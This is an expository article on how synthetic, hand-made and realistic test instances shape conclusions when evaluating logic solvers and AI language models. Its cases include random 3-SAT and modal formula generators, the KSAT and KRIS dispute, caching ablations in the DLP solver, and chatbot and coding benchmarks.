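# Synthetic and realistic test instances in the evaluation of reasoning systems and AI

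## Test instances and the use they stand for

Removing a cache from a reasoning program made no difference on randomly generated formulas, but it made loading a medical ontology about eighteen times slower. A medical ontology is a formal catalogue of medical terms and the relations between them. A developer who tested only on the random formulas would have had good reason to delete the cache.

Nobody can run a program on every problem its users will bring, so testers run it on a smaller collection and infer how it will do on the rest. Logicians do this with reasoning programs, and AI companies do it with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Testers in both fields can use random problems, problems written for the test, or problems from actual use, and their conclusions can depend on which they choose.

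The reasoning program in the example decides whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some interpretation makes it true. For simple formulas, an interpretation assigns true or false to each variable. For example, a formula with three variables, A, B and C, might combine three conditions: at least one of A and B is true; if A is true then so is C; B and C are not both true. Setting A and C to true and B to false meets all three, so the formula is satisfiable. If a fourth condition requires A and B to have the same value, none of the eight possible assignments meets all four, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

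A program that settles such questions is called a solver. Ontologies need a richer logic than this one, but their solvers also break a large problem into smaller ones. Satisfiability caching stores whether a subproblem was satisfiable, so that the solver can reuse the answer if it recurs. If subproblems hardly ever recur, the cache saves almost no work. How often they recur depends heavily on the formulas, so the choice of test formulas can determine whether caching appears useful.

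A test instance is one problem that a tester gives to a system, such as a formula, a coding task, or a conversation. The target population consists of the problems the system will meet in use, each with the frequency at which it occurs. A synthetic instance is made for testing by a random generator, a person following a pattern, or a model. A realistic instance comes from actual use or closely follows it. A representative test set contains instances in about the same proportions as the target population, or is weighted to match them.

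The word "representative" is also used more loosely. In 2013 work on solvers, Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues built what they called representative benchmark sets by sampling from a large and varied stock of instances while calibrating their difficulty and similarity to one another. Such sets are sensible for developing a solver that copes with many kinds of problem, but they do not match how often different instances occur in any particular use.

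Testers often cannot use target instances and must use a proxy set in their place. In *Evaluating Instance Generators by Configuration*, Bayless, Tompkins and Hoos (2014) explained why solver developers often need one. Few industrial formulas are public, many are too large for the repeated runs that design work needs, and developers who keep tuning on the same few risk overfitting their solver to them. Random formulas are the obvious proxy, but they are risky because solvers that do well on them tend to do poorly on industrial formulas, and vice versa. The field's competitions therefore run separate tracks for the two. Bayless and colleagues contrasted this situation with ordinary machine learning, where the training data typically represent the data used for the final test.

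### Where test inputs come from

Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and Sebastiani (2000) listed five sources of test inputs for modal logic solvers. Many ontology languages are closely related to modal logics.

*Past inputs* are problems that users have already posed. They have the structure of real use, even if nobody knows what that structure is. But their supply is limited, their owners may keep them private, and a new system has none of its own.

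*Variations on past inputs* let a tester make more test instances from a small supply of real problems. The tester renames, recombines or enlarges the problems while keeping much of their structure. These changes can destroy whatever made the originals easy or hard, and the tester may not know what that was.

*Hand-made inputs* are designed to test a known difficulty, so they are good at exposing a specific weakness, and the author usually knows the right answer in advance. But they reflect the author's idea of what is difficult, which may have little to do with the problems users run into.

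*Systematic enumeration* covers every input up to some size, but that size has to be very small. With three variables, there are eight possible conditions of the form "at least one of these three holds", where each variable may appear plain or negated, and so 256 possible sets of conditions. With four variables, and still three per condition, there are 32 conditions and about 4.3 billion sets. Small cases can also be unbalanced. Of the 256 sets, only the one containing all eight conditions is unsatisfiable.

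*Random generation* can produce any number of instances of a chosen size and difficulty, which makes statistical analysis easy. But the instances have only the structure the generator puts into them.

Language models have since become another source of test instances. They can write questions that look hand-made, and as many of them as random generation can produce. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot first searches the faculty's pages and documents, and a language model then answers from the results. To test the search step, they had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the documents and compared these with 322 questions that 89 students had recently needed answered.

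### Three ways a test can differ from use

The most visible difference is in the content of the instances. Kucia and Gawlik's generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8; a student might write just "Timetable?". The pattern is similar in coding. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that users had typed to coding assistants with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used collections of programming tasks. It found that 88% of the real requests were sparse, little more than "Server crashes on empty input, fix it.", compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. The other benchmark statements often explained how to reproduce the fault and which software versions were involved, details that real users rarely provide. *RealSWE* infers that the benchmarks probably overstate how well models code in practice. That is plausible, but counting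 the missing details does not by itself measure how much they raise scores.

Selection is harder to notice because every instance may be genuine. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and everything not in English, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. A language model checked each prompt against seven criteria, such as specificity, domain knowledge and complexity. They removed prompts that met fewer than six criteria and topics with a low average. The final set, Arena-Hard-Auto, contains 500 prompts, two from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

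Arena users wrote the prompts in that set, but the set is not representative of what people write. In *Introducing Hard Prompts*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used a model to label over a million Arena prompts by the same criteria, and only about 20% met six or more. Prompts such as "hello" and "what is cake" scored lowest. The hard prompts included a long question about routing a home server's mail through a mobile data card and everything else through the ordinary connection. The filtered set leans towards technical problem-solving, but computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, according to Harvard D3's account of a study of consumer use. Choosing real prompts for difficulty therefore keeps the content realistic but changes how often each kind of request appears.

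How often the same answer recurs can by itself change a score considerably. A quarter of the student questions that Kucia and Gawlik could score had the same answer page, the academic calendar. They calculated that a search engine that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would include the right page for 54.5% of the students' questions and 23.3% of the generated ones. The student questions are also a stand-in for actual traffic, since they came from a survey rather than from logs. Kucia and Gawlik removed duplicates before counting, so actual traffic may well be more concentrated.

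A test can also differ from use in its environment and its scoring. Environment fidelity is how closely the tools, state and settings of a test match those in use. A solver that needs forty seconds for a formula passes in a competition that allows ten minutes but fails inside a design tool that waits only five seconds. As for scoring, in Arena-Hard-Auto a language model compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, and users do not vote. In Warsaw, Kucia and Gawlik could not match 157 of the 322 student questions (49%) to a single fixed page, because the questions needed live data or personal details or were too vague. A measure that checks whether the search found the right page cannot score such questions. The right response to some of them is to refuse or to refer the student to staff, and the generated questions never call for either.

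These differences can occur together, and it helps to know which one is affecting the results. The search did much worse on the students' questions than on the generated ones. A different mix of topics does not explain the drop, because Kucia and Gawlik found that it remained after they controlled for topic and that it appeared in six of the seven largest topics the two sets shared.

### Four kinds of conclusion

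How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Some testers want an absolute score, such as a search engine finding the right page for 90% of questions. Others only want a ranking, to pick the better of two systems. A developer may want to know what one component contributes, and usually finds out by ablation (switching the component off and measuring the change). A company about to release a model may need to know how often something will happen in use, such as the model giving out dangerous instructions.

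The Warsaw figures bear on the first three. The setup that did best on the generated questions put the right page among its first five results for 89.6% of them, but for 52.7% of the students' questions. The ranking also disappeared, as three setups that had scored 82.0%, 84.9% and 89.6% on the generated questions came within two percentage points of one another on the students' questions, a difference of three questions out of 165. The component, a keyword search added to a search by meaning, raised the score from 84.9% to 89.6% on the generated questions. On the students' questions, the score fell from 54.5% to 52.7% and each query took 2.70 seconds instead of 1.57. The generated questions thus suggested a benefit that the students' questions did not confirm, whereas the artificial instances used with the cache had hidden one.

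Rankings are not always so fragile, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose requests come in two kinds, ordinary and hard. If a share *p* of requests is hard, a system's overall failure rate is

(1 − *p*) × (its failure rate on ordinary requests) + *p* × (its failure rate on hard requests).

Suppose two assistants, X and Y, are tested on a set of requests of which half are hard, but in use only one request in a thousand is hard.

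| | Ordinary requests | Hard requests | Test set (half hard) | Use (1 in 1,000 hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X fails on | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 0.11% |
| Y fails on | 0.2% | 20% | 10.1% | 0.22% |

X is better than Y on both kinds of request, so it beats Y in the test and in use, and no change in the mix of requests can reverse that. X's failure rate does depend on the mix, and is about 46 times as high in the test as in use. The test also draws attention to the wrong kind of request, since about nine in ten of X's failures in use come from ordinary requests.

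If Y fails on only 0.05% of ordinary requests and nothing else changes, X still does better on the test, with a failure rate of 5.05% against about 10% for Y. In use, Y does better, with a failure rate of 0.07% against 0.11% for X. A system that is better on every kind of instance ranks higher whatever the mix. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the proportions. The same is true of a component's benefit, which is measured by comparing a system with and without it. Even when a change of mix does not affect whether the component helps, it may affect how much.

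Li, Chiang and colleagues reported a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard-Auto's results and the Arena's rankings by human vote, although the 500 prompts are far from a representative sample of what visitors ask. They also compared 250 random prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with 250 that their filter had picked from the same source. The random prompts gave a rank correlation of 45.5% with the human ranking, and the filtered ones gave 91.5%. With a few hundred prompts, then, the less representative set ordered the models better, probably because most models handle easy prompts about equally well.

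But filtering for difficulty can also reorder models, so which model is better can depend on who is using it. *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis by LMArena, the company behind the Arena, used data from December 2025 to compare scores on general prompts with scores on the hardest prompts from expert users. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were practically tied on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but scored 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 105 points means the stronger model wins about 65% of the comparisons.

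Rates are the most demanding of the four, and for harmful behaviour the proportions are largely unknown. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is to be expected, since few people ask a chatbot for a weapon. A model that complies with 5% of the benchmark prompts may therefore comply with a very different share of its users' requests.

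A tester who knew the true proportions could correct for this by reweighting, as in the formula above. The correction works only if the test includes every kind of request that matters, and if the model fails on each kind as often in the test as in use. For attacks on AI models, both the proportions and the content are hard to obtain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* identifies no large public collection of real attacks to compare the two benchmarks with, so it makes no claim about how far they are from real attacks.

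## How random formulas are generated, and how a generator can mislead

Someone who generates formulas at random chooses the mix and so knows it exactly, whereas nobody knows what mix of attacks AI models face. Random formulas can still be a poor test, because they may be so easy that almost any method solves them, or they may have some peculiarity that one solver happens to handle well. Published work on solvers has suffered from both problems.

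In 1979 Goldberg analysed how long a standard procedure takes on random formulas. The procedure picks a variable, tries it as true and then, if that fails, as false, and simplifies the formula after each choice. The formulas consisted of clauses, each requiring at least one of its literals (variables or negated variables) to be true. Goldberg's generator put each possible literal into each clause with a fixed probability, and the procedure was fast on average. Franco and Paull showed in 1983 that it was fast because the formulas were easy, as Cook and Mitchell (1997) recount in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*. With many variables the clauses become long and easy to satisfy, so a few random guesses at an assignment will almost certainly include one that works.

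### Random 3-SAT and its hard region

In random 3-SAT, the tester chooses the number of variables, N, and clauses, L. The generator builds each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed that random formulas can be hard if the tester uses the right kind of generator and the right settings. Cheeseman and colleagues had obtained hard formulas in 1991 by translating hard graph-colouring problems, according to *Some Results on Random Mixed SAT Problems* (2023).

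The most important setting is the ratio of clauses to variables. Cook and Mitchell plotted its effect for formulas with 50 variables. The standard procedure solves most formulas very quickly below about three clauses per variable and needs moderately more work above about six. Between those ratios, the work rises dramatically and peaks near the ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable, which is known as the easy-hard-easy pattern.

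Crawford and Auton (1996) explained in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT* why formulas with very few or very many clauses are easy. A formula with few clauses usually has many solutions, so a solver soon finds one. With very many clauses, most attempts reach a contradiction early and the solver can abandon them. The hard formulas have few solutions but many partial assignments that look promising for a long time.

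Crawford and Auton also used several million random formulas to locate the halfway point. For 20 variables it is about 91 clauses, or 4.55 per variable, and for 200 variables about 854, or 4.27 per variable. Their best-fitting curve levels off at 4.258. The change becomes more abrupt as formulas grow, so for large random formulas the ratio alone predicts satisfiability well. The pattern also appears with solvers newer than those of the 1990s. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) found the peak near 4.26 for 75 variables with MiniSat, a solver that learns from the contradictions it finds.

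This gives testers an endless supply of hard formulas. Crawford and Auton argued that such formulas are also relevant to real problems, because once a good solver has exploited all the regularities in a real problem, what remains is presumably a random one. They conceded that no solver is likely to exploit all the structure. They also warned against applying the ratio to formulas from other sources, such as translated scheduling problems. These may have a halfway point too, but probably at an unrelated ratio. Gent and Walsh (1993), in *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT*, wanted test problems with a well-defined distribution, a few simple parameters and a resemblance to real problems. They noted that getting all three is often difficult; random 3-SAT offers the first two.

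Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions where random formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. But Crawford and Auton, using their own solver, found no hard formulas among those with few clauses; the hardest were many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formulas near the halfway point. As Cook and Mitchell pointed out, difficulty usually has to mean difficulty for a particular solver. This caused more trouble when researchers applied the method to modal logic.

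### From plain variables to modal formulas

Modal logic extends ordinary logic from a single situation to several, called worlds, with arrows leading from some worlds to others. The formula □A, read "box A", is true in a world exactly when A is true in every world that arrows from that world lead to. A formula can use several kinds of arrow, each with its own box. In an ontology, the worlds are things and the arrows are relations between them, so a box can express that all of a patient's infections are viral.

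Suppose a formula requires that □(A or B) is false and that □A or □C is true. The first condition requires an arrow to some world where A and B are both false. If □A is true, A must be true in that world, which is a contradiction. If □C is true instead, C must be true there, which is compatible with A and B being false, so the formula is satisfiable. A modal solver spends much of its time on small checks like these of whether a world with certain properties can exist.

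Giunchiglia and Sebastiani adapted random 3-SAT to this logic in 1996. Their generator produces clauses of three literals each and has five main settings: the maximum depth to which boxes may be nested (*d*), the number of clauses (*L*), the number of variables (*N*), the number of kinds of box (*m*), and the probability that an atom is a plain variable rather than a box with its contents (*p*).

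1. For a formula, it makes *L* clauses, all of which must hold.
2. For a clause, it makes three atoms and negates each with probability one half.
3. For an atom of depth *d*, it picks a plain variable with probability *p*. Otherwise it picks one of the *m* boxes and fills it with a new clause, made in the same way from atoms of depth *d* − 1.
4. At depth 0, every atom is a plain variable.

With *d* = 1, for example, a clause might require that A is true, or that □(A or not B or C) is false, or that □(B or C or not A) is true.

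These settings determine how many different atoms are available. The count is simplest when *p* = 0, there is one kind of box, and each clause must contain three different atoms. Let D(*d*, *N*) be the number of distinct atoms of depth *d*, and let C(*n*, 3) be the number of ways to choose three things from *n*. Then

D(0, *N*) = *N*

D(*d*, *N*) = 8 · C(D(*d* − 1, *N*), 3).

The factor of 8 arises because each of the three chosen atoms may be plain or negated. With three variables, there are 3 atoms at depth 0, 8 · C(3, 3) = 8 at depth 1, 8 · C(8, 3) = 448 at depth 2, and about 119 million at depth 3.

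A formula with 100 clauses has 300 places for atoms at its top level. At depth 1, only eight atoms are available to fill them, so atoms repeat often, while at depth 3 hardly any atom appears twice. A small change in depth can thus change how much repetition a solver encounters, which matters for caching.

### The dispute over KSAT and KRIS

Giunchiglia and Sebastiani used the generator to compare KSAT, a new solver, with an existing one called KRIS. KSAT first treats each box as a plain variable and looks for a true-or-false assignment with a procedure like the one Goldberg studied. It then checks whether the worlds required by that assignment can exist. KRIS uses the tableau method, which breaks a formula into its parts and opens a new branch for each alternative in an "or".

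They generated 100 formulas at each ratio of clauses to variables, up to 40, and compared median running times. They concluded that KSAT was orders of magnitude faster than earlier solvers, and that solvers built like KSAT were bound to be more efficient than tableau solvers. They also reported partial evidence that modal formulas showed an easy-hard-easy pattern whatever the settings.

Hustadt and Schmidt (1997), in *On evaluating decision procedures for modal logic*, repeated the comparison and disputed all three. They had their own competing method, which translates modal formulas into first-order logic and passes them to SPASS, a general theorem prover. Schmidt had helped develop the translation. But much of their case rests on the formulas and on changes to KSAT and KRIS, so it does not depend on how well the translation performed.

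Random 3-SAT picks three different variables for each clause, but the modal generator could pick the same one more than once, so it produced clauses such as "A or not A or A", which is always true. If such a clause is inside a box, the box is also always true, and its negation is a contradiction. With three variables, only two in nine clauses without boxes contain three different variables, and five in twelve are always true. Hustadt and Schmidt measured how much the formulas shrank when a program removed such material. On average, a quarter of the original size remained for three variables and depth 5, and half remained for five variables and depth 2.

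KSAT removed this material before it started, but KRIS did not, so Hustadt and Schmidt ran KSAT without the cleaning step and KRIS with it. KSAT's running times changed by orders of magnitude. On formulas with five variables and between 11 and 20 clauses per variable, it could no longer settle half of them within 1,000 seconds. KRIS came much closer to KSAT when it used the cleaning step, although KSAT was still faster. A good part of the advantage that Giunchiglia and Sebastiani had credited to KSAT's method came from this step, which any solver could use.

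Adding variables reversed the ranking at some ratios of clauses to variables. With eight variables, KRIS with cleaning was faster than KSAT between about 4 and 11 clauses per variable, and with ten variables between about 3 and 9. Formulas in this range are mostly satisfiable, so KRIS could usually follow its first branch to a solution. KSAT checked the worlds required so far before every new choice, and repeated many checks that caching is meant to avoid.

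Hustadt and Schmidt traced most of the remaining gap to the order in which the solvers worked. Suppose a formula requires A, B, and that A and B are not both true, and also contains *k* clauses of three boxes each. KSAT processes the single variables first and finds the contradiction in a few steps. KRIS splits the other clauses first and can create 3ᵏ branches, each containing the same contradiction. For *k* = 20, that is about 3.5 billion branches. A tableau solver could simplify earlier, so the gap does not show that the tableau method is inherently slower.

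The translation method did not show the easy-hard-easy pattern. Its median time rose as the formulas grew, with no peak. Hustadt and Schmidt concluded that the peak was an artefact of KSAT and KRIS and not a property of the formulas. The result shows that the pattern does not appear for every solver. The formulas may still have contributed to the peak, because it occurred where formulas that a single world could satisfy were becoming rare, which depends on the generator.

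They also objected to reporting only medians, which leave out how long the slower half of the runs took. On formulas with five variables, the translation method finished at least 90 of the 100 formulas at every ratio. The Logics Workbench, another solver they tested, finished barely 60% at some ratios, even with the cleaning step added. A user might well prefer a solver that rarely fails, even if its median is slightly worse.

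### Unsatisfiable without any modal reasoning

The contradiction between A and B in the example above involves no boxes. Hustadt and Schmidt called a formula trivially unsatisfiable if its purely propositional clauses already contradict one another. They found that almost all the unsatisfiable formulas in the original tests were of this kind. A solver could refute them by trying at most 32 assignments to the plain variables, without looking inside any box.

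Requiring three different variables per clause does not fix this. In a formula with three variables, *p* = 0.5 and 144 clauses, each of the three atoms in a top-level clause is a plain variable with probability one half, so the clause is purely propositional with probability one eighth. On average, 144 / 8 = 18 clauses are purely propositional.

Each of the eight possible clauses on three variables rules out a different one of the eight assignments, so the purely propositional part is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains all eight clauses.

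The chance of this is the same as the chance of collecting all eight pictures in a set after buying *n* packets with one random picture in each. The probability that a particular clause is missing after *n* draws is (7/8)ⁿ. Multiplying by eight counts the cases in which two clauses are missing twice, so a correction for pairs is needed, then one for triples, and so on:

P(all eight appear) = 1 − 8(7/8)ⁿ + 28(6/8)ⁿ − 56(5/8)ⁿ + 70(4/8)ⁿ − …

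For *n* = 18 the first four terms are 1 − 0.723 + 0.158 − 0.012, and the rest add less than 0.001, so the probability is about 0.42. The number of purely propositional clauses varies around 18 from one formula to the next, and allowing for this lowers the probability to 0.41.

Crawford and Auton put the halfway point for three-variable formulas at around 19 clauses. The calculation agrees, giving 0.48 for 19 clauses and 0.53 for 20.

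So about two in five of these formulas are unsatisfiable for reasons unrelated to modal logic, however deeply their boxes are nested. A solver with poor modal reasoning can do well on them, and a developer who improves the modal part may see no benefit.

### The repair and its cost

Hustadt and Schmidt proposed three changes to the generator. It should put three different variables in each innermost clause, so that no box contains a clause that is always true. It should set *p* to 0, so that every top-level atom is a box and purely propositional clauses cannot occur. Finally, it should use a single kind of box and a depth of 1, because more kinds of box and greater depth had not made the formulas much harder. Going from depth 2 to depth 5 made the formulas about five times as long but only tripled KSAT's running time.

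The new formulas were much harder than any the original settings had produced. None were trivially unsatisfiable, and far fewer were satisfiable in a single world. On these formulas, KSAT still beat KRIS and the Logics Workbench, even when those two systems had the cleaning step, and the translation method beat all three. Bad formulas therefore did not fully explain KSAT's lead over KRIS, but the results did not support the claims about how large or inevitable that lead was.

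The reasoning behind the third change is weaker. Hustadt and Schmidt had measured the effects of depth and the number of boxes on the old formulas, where almost every unsatisfiable formula was trivially unsatisfiable. They noted themselves that the contents of the boxes are irrelevant in such formulas. Depth made little difference in those tests, but that is weak evidence of how much it matters once modal reasoning is needed.

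Setting the depth to 1 also makes the problem easier in theory. A formula with *L* clauses then contains at most 3*L* boxes. If the formula is satisfiable, a starting world and one more world for each false box are enough to satisfy it, which makes at most 3*L* + 1 worlds. Checking that these worlds satisfy the formula is quick, so the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Like ordinary satisfiability, modal satisfiability at depth 1 is NP-complete.

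With no limit on nesting, modal satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Modal satisfiability is hard because each world can require further worlds, whose number may double with every level of nesting. Any fixed limit on depth puts the problem in NP, but a limit of 1 removes nesting.

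The repaired formulas require little modal reasoning. Once KSAT has decided which boxes are true, each world it has to check involves only plain variables. With four variables, one of the sizes Hustadt and Schmidt used, each check involves at most 16 assignments. Plain variables appear alongside boxes in most ontologies, but never in these formulas. The formulas are hard mainly because there are many combinations of true and false boxes to try, so they mostly test the propositional search.

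A generator can avoid purely propositional clauses without giving up depth by fixing the number of plain variables in each clause instead of leaving it to chance. If half the clauses contain one plain variable and half contain two, plain variables still make up half of all the atoms, as with *p* = 0.5. But every clause has at least one box, so trivial unsatisfiability is impossible at any depth.

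The generators that followed in 2000 and 2003 tried to correct the faults without restricting tests to depth 1. Patel-Schneider and Sebastiani (2003), in *A New General Method to Generate Random Modal Formulae*, considered none of the earlier generators very satisfactory. Their generator corrects and generalises the 1996 design, can produce a much wider variety of formulas, and in principle covers the whole input space. They reported that its test sets were much more suitable for the solvers of the time.

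A generator that can produce every kind of formula does not necessarily produce each kind as often as users do. The tester still has to choose the generator's settings, and settings that separate good solvers from bad ones may produce formulas unlike those in any ontology.

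## Satisfiability caching on random, hand-made and realistic problems

The eighteenfold slowdown on the medical ontology comes from *Comparing Subsumption Optimizations* (1998), in which Horrocks and Patel-Schneider switched off one solver's components one at a time. They tested the solver on the ontology, a hand-made collection of problems, and random formulas generated with Hustadt and Schmidt's repaired settings. Without its cache, the solver failed on about a tenth of the hand-made problems it could otherwise solve.

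### Description logics and the tableau procedure

A description logic is a language for writing ontologies. It has concepts, such as "lung" and "patient", and roles, such as "affects", which relate one thing to another. An ontology is a list of axioms in this language. Here is a small one:

- Every pneumonia affects some lung.
- Every lung abscess affects some lung.
- A lung patient is a patient who has something that affects some lung.
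- A complex case is a patient who has some pneumonia and some lung abscess.

When a solver loads an ontology, it classifies the concepts, which means working out which are more general than others. "Lung patient" subsumes (is at least as general as) "complex case" if every complex case must be a lung patient. The solver tests this as a satisfiability problem by checking whether there could be a complex case that is not a lung patient. If there could not, the subsumption holds.

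The tableau procedure answers the question by trying to build an example of such a case. Each node represents one thing in the example, and its label is the set of concepts that thing must fall under.

1. The procedure starts with one node, x, whose label is {complex case, not lung patient}.
2. It replaces these concepts with their definitions. So x is a patient who has some pneumonia and some lung abscess. Since x is not a lung patient, either x is not a patient, or x has only things that affect no lung.
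3. It tries "not a patient". This contradicts the definition of a complex case, so the procedure goes back and tries the other alternative.
4. Because x has some pneumonia, the procedure creates a successor node, y, for it. Its label is {pneumonia, affects no lung}, because x has only things that affect no lung.
5. Every pneumonia affects some lung, so the procedure creates a node for that lung. Its label is {lung, not lung}, which is a contradiction.

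No alternatives remain, so every complex case is a lung patient. If the procedure had finished expanding the nodes without finding a contradiction, they would have formed an example of a complex case that is not a lung patient. The nodes correspond to worlds in modal logic, and "has only" corresponds to the box operator.

Horrocks and Patel-Schneider's companion paper, *Optimising Propositional Modal Satisfiability for Description Logic Subsumption* (1998), describes this basic procedure as too slow for a useful system. Loading an ontology with a couple of thousand definitions can take tens of thousands of satisfiability tests, and one bad test can stop the whole process. KRIS, the tableau solver from the dispute with KSAT, got stuck on a single subsumption in the medical ontology.

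### How the cache works

Suppose the solver checks only whether a complex case can exist. It creates nodes labelled {pneumonia} and {lung abscess}, each of which leads to its own node labelled {lung}. The ontology above has no axioms about lungs, so the repetition adds almost no work. In a real ontology, a lung might have lobes, arteries and nerves, each with its own axioms, and the procedure would build nodes for all of them twice, then again for every other lung disease it classified. Repetition appears even in very small examples. In *Optimizations for Tableau Procedures*, Rudolph works through an ontology of three axioms, and two of the four nodes in the resulting tableau have the same label.

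The cache stores labels together with the answer to whether a thing with that label can exist. Horrocks sets out the procedure in his chapter of *The Description Logic Handbook*:

1. At each node, the solver first does everything that requires no new node, including choosing between alternatives.
2. It then creates a successor and collects its complete initial label. This consists of the concept that called for the successor, plus whatever the "only" conditions of the parent node add.
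3. It looks for the same set of concepts in the cache. If the stored answer is "satisfiable", it moves on to the next successor. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", it goes back to an earlier choice.
4. If the set is not in the cache, it expands the node in the usual way and stores the answer.

The order matters because each stored answer applies to a whole label. If the parent could add another concept later, the solver would have looked up an incomplete label.

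A cache hit saves the work at the node and at every node below it. But the labels have to match exactly, so a stored answer for {lung} can't be reused for {lung, not inflamed}. Horrocks describes a looser match, which relies on the fact that any subset of a satisfiable set of concepts is satisfiable and any superset of an unsatisfiable set is unsatisfiable. A cache that used this would find more answers, but each lookup would take longer, and Horrocks thought it was not yet clear whether this would be worthwhile.

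Caching also uses memory. The basic procedure can discard each node after processing it, so its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A cache has to keep the labels, whose number grows exponentially in the worst case.

### When a stored answer is wrong

In some description logics, the label does not settle whether a node is satisfiable, and a solver that reuses answers carelessly will make mistakes.

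One cause is blocking. Suppose an ontology states that every person has a parent who is a person. The basic procedure would create parents forever, so solvers stop when a new node repeats the label of one of its ancestors. The solver then assumes that the new node is satisfiable if the ancestor is, but it has not finished testing the ancestor, which may still turn out to be unsatisfiable for another reason. Any "satisfiable" answer for a node between the two is therefore provisional, and storing it could make later results wrong. Horrocks's procedure stores "unsatisfiable" answers but not these provisional ones. DLP, the solver in the 1998 tests, has a third value, "unknown", which it updates once it has determined whether the ancestor is satisfiable.

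Inverse roles cause a different problem, because they let a successor impose conditions on its parent. Suppose that isolation wards accommodate only infectious patients, and that "accommodates" is the inverse of "stays in". An isolation ward can exist, so the cache holds "satisfiable" for {isolation ward}. If the solver relies on this entry when it tests whether a non-infectious patient can stay in an isolation ward, it wrongly answers yes. The correct answer is no, because expanding the ward shows that the patient must be infectious.

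In *Tableau Caching for Description Logics with Inverse and Transitive Roles*, Ding and Haarslev attributed much of the slowdown on ontologies with inverse roles to the optimisations that solvers must give up, especially satisfiability caching. They proposed estimating in advance which conditions might pass back to a parent node, as a step towards making caching safe again. How much a cache can help therefore depends on the language of the ontology as well as on how often its labels recur.

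### Switching off parts of DLP

Patel-Schneider wrote DLP at Bell Labs as an experimental solver. Besides caching, it has two other optimisations that matter for the comparison.

*Semantic branching* keeps the solver from retrying an alternative that has already failed. Suppose a label contains "C or D" and "C or E", and C is unsatisfiable for reasons that take a long time to find. The basic procedure tries C for the first condition, fails, chooses D, and then tries C again for the second. With semantic branching, the solver adds "not C" to the label after the first failure, so D and E follow at once. KSAT's search works the same way.

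With *backjumping*, the solver tags every concept with the choices it depends on, so that after a contradiction it can skip the choices that played no part. Suppose a patient's label contains twenty unrelated "or" conditions and also requires that the patient has some severe pneumonia and that nothing the patient has is a pneumonia. The solver makes all twenty choices before it creates the successor and finds the contradiction. The basic procedure then revises the choices one by one and can reach the same contradiction 2²⁰ times, or about a million. With backjumping, the solver stops after finding it once, because the contradiction depends on none of the twenty choices.

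The hand-made problems came from Tableaux'98, a comparison of modal provers. They cover three modal logics, with nine classes of formula for each. Every class has a provable and an unprovable version, and each version is a series of 21 problems of increasing difficulty, which makes 1,134 problems in all. A solver has 100 seconds for each problem. DLP solved 928 of the problems with all its features switched on and 839 without caching.

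The random formulas were the set Hustadt and Schmidt named PS12, with four variables and boxes nested to a depth of 1. Caching had no effect on them.

The realistic test was GALEN, a medical ontology. DLP loaded it in 264 seconds with everything switched on and in 4,808 seconds without caching.

| Switched off | Artificial problems | Loading GALEN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 928 hand-made problems solved | 264 seconds |
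| Caching | 839 hand-made problems solved; no change on PS12 | 4,808 seconds |
| Semantic branching | Largest loss on both sets | 199 seconds |
| Backjumping | Smaller loss than caching on the hand-made problems | Over 10,000 seconds |

Semantic branching was the most effective optimisation on both artificial sets, but the GALEN ontology loaded a quarter faster without it. A developer with only the artificial problems would have put most effort into a component that slowed the solver down on the ontology. Backjumping mattered most on GALEN. Caching cannot replace backjumping in cases like the severe pneumonia, because a lookup shortens each of the million visits to the contradiction but does not avoid any of them.

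Horrocks later reported similarly in the *Handbook* that semantic branching was most effective on random problems, especially those with so many clauses that they are probably unsatisfiable, and of little benefit on realistic ontologies. One likely reason is that random formulas reuse a few variables, so ruling out one alternative often settles several clauses. In an ontology, the alternatives are often whole concepts that appear in only one condition. Adding "not C" then helps the solver little, and if C is a large concept, its negation can create more work.

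The hand-made and GALEN results for caching are hard to compare because the first are counts of solved problems and the second are times. Without caching, the solver lost 89 of 928 hand-made problems, an average of 1.6 in each of the 54 series, and was eighteen times slower on GALEN. Difficulty rises steeply within the hand-made series, so even a large slowdown may reduce the count only slightly. If each problem takes twice as long as the one before, a solver that becomes eighteen times slower solves only about four fewer problems in a series. The count also omits some of the benefit of caching. In the companion paper's results, DLP solved all 21 problems in 35 of the series, and solving the same problems faster does not raise the count.

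Caching could have a far larger effect on a single series than on the total. According to Horrocks, DLP with caching solved every problem in some series in under a tenth of a second, with little sign that the later problems were harder. Without caching, the time grew exponentially and the larger problems exceeded the time limit. Making a problem harder by repeating a pattern also creates more identical subproblems. Horrocks and Patel-Schneider thought the regular structure of the hand-made formulas tended to exaggerate the value of caching, especially for satisfiable formulas.

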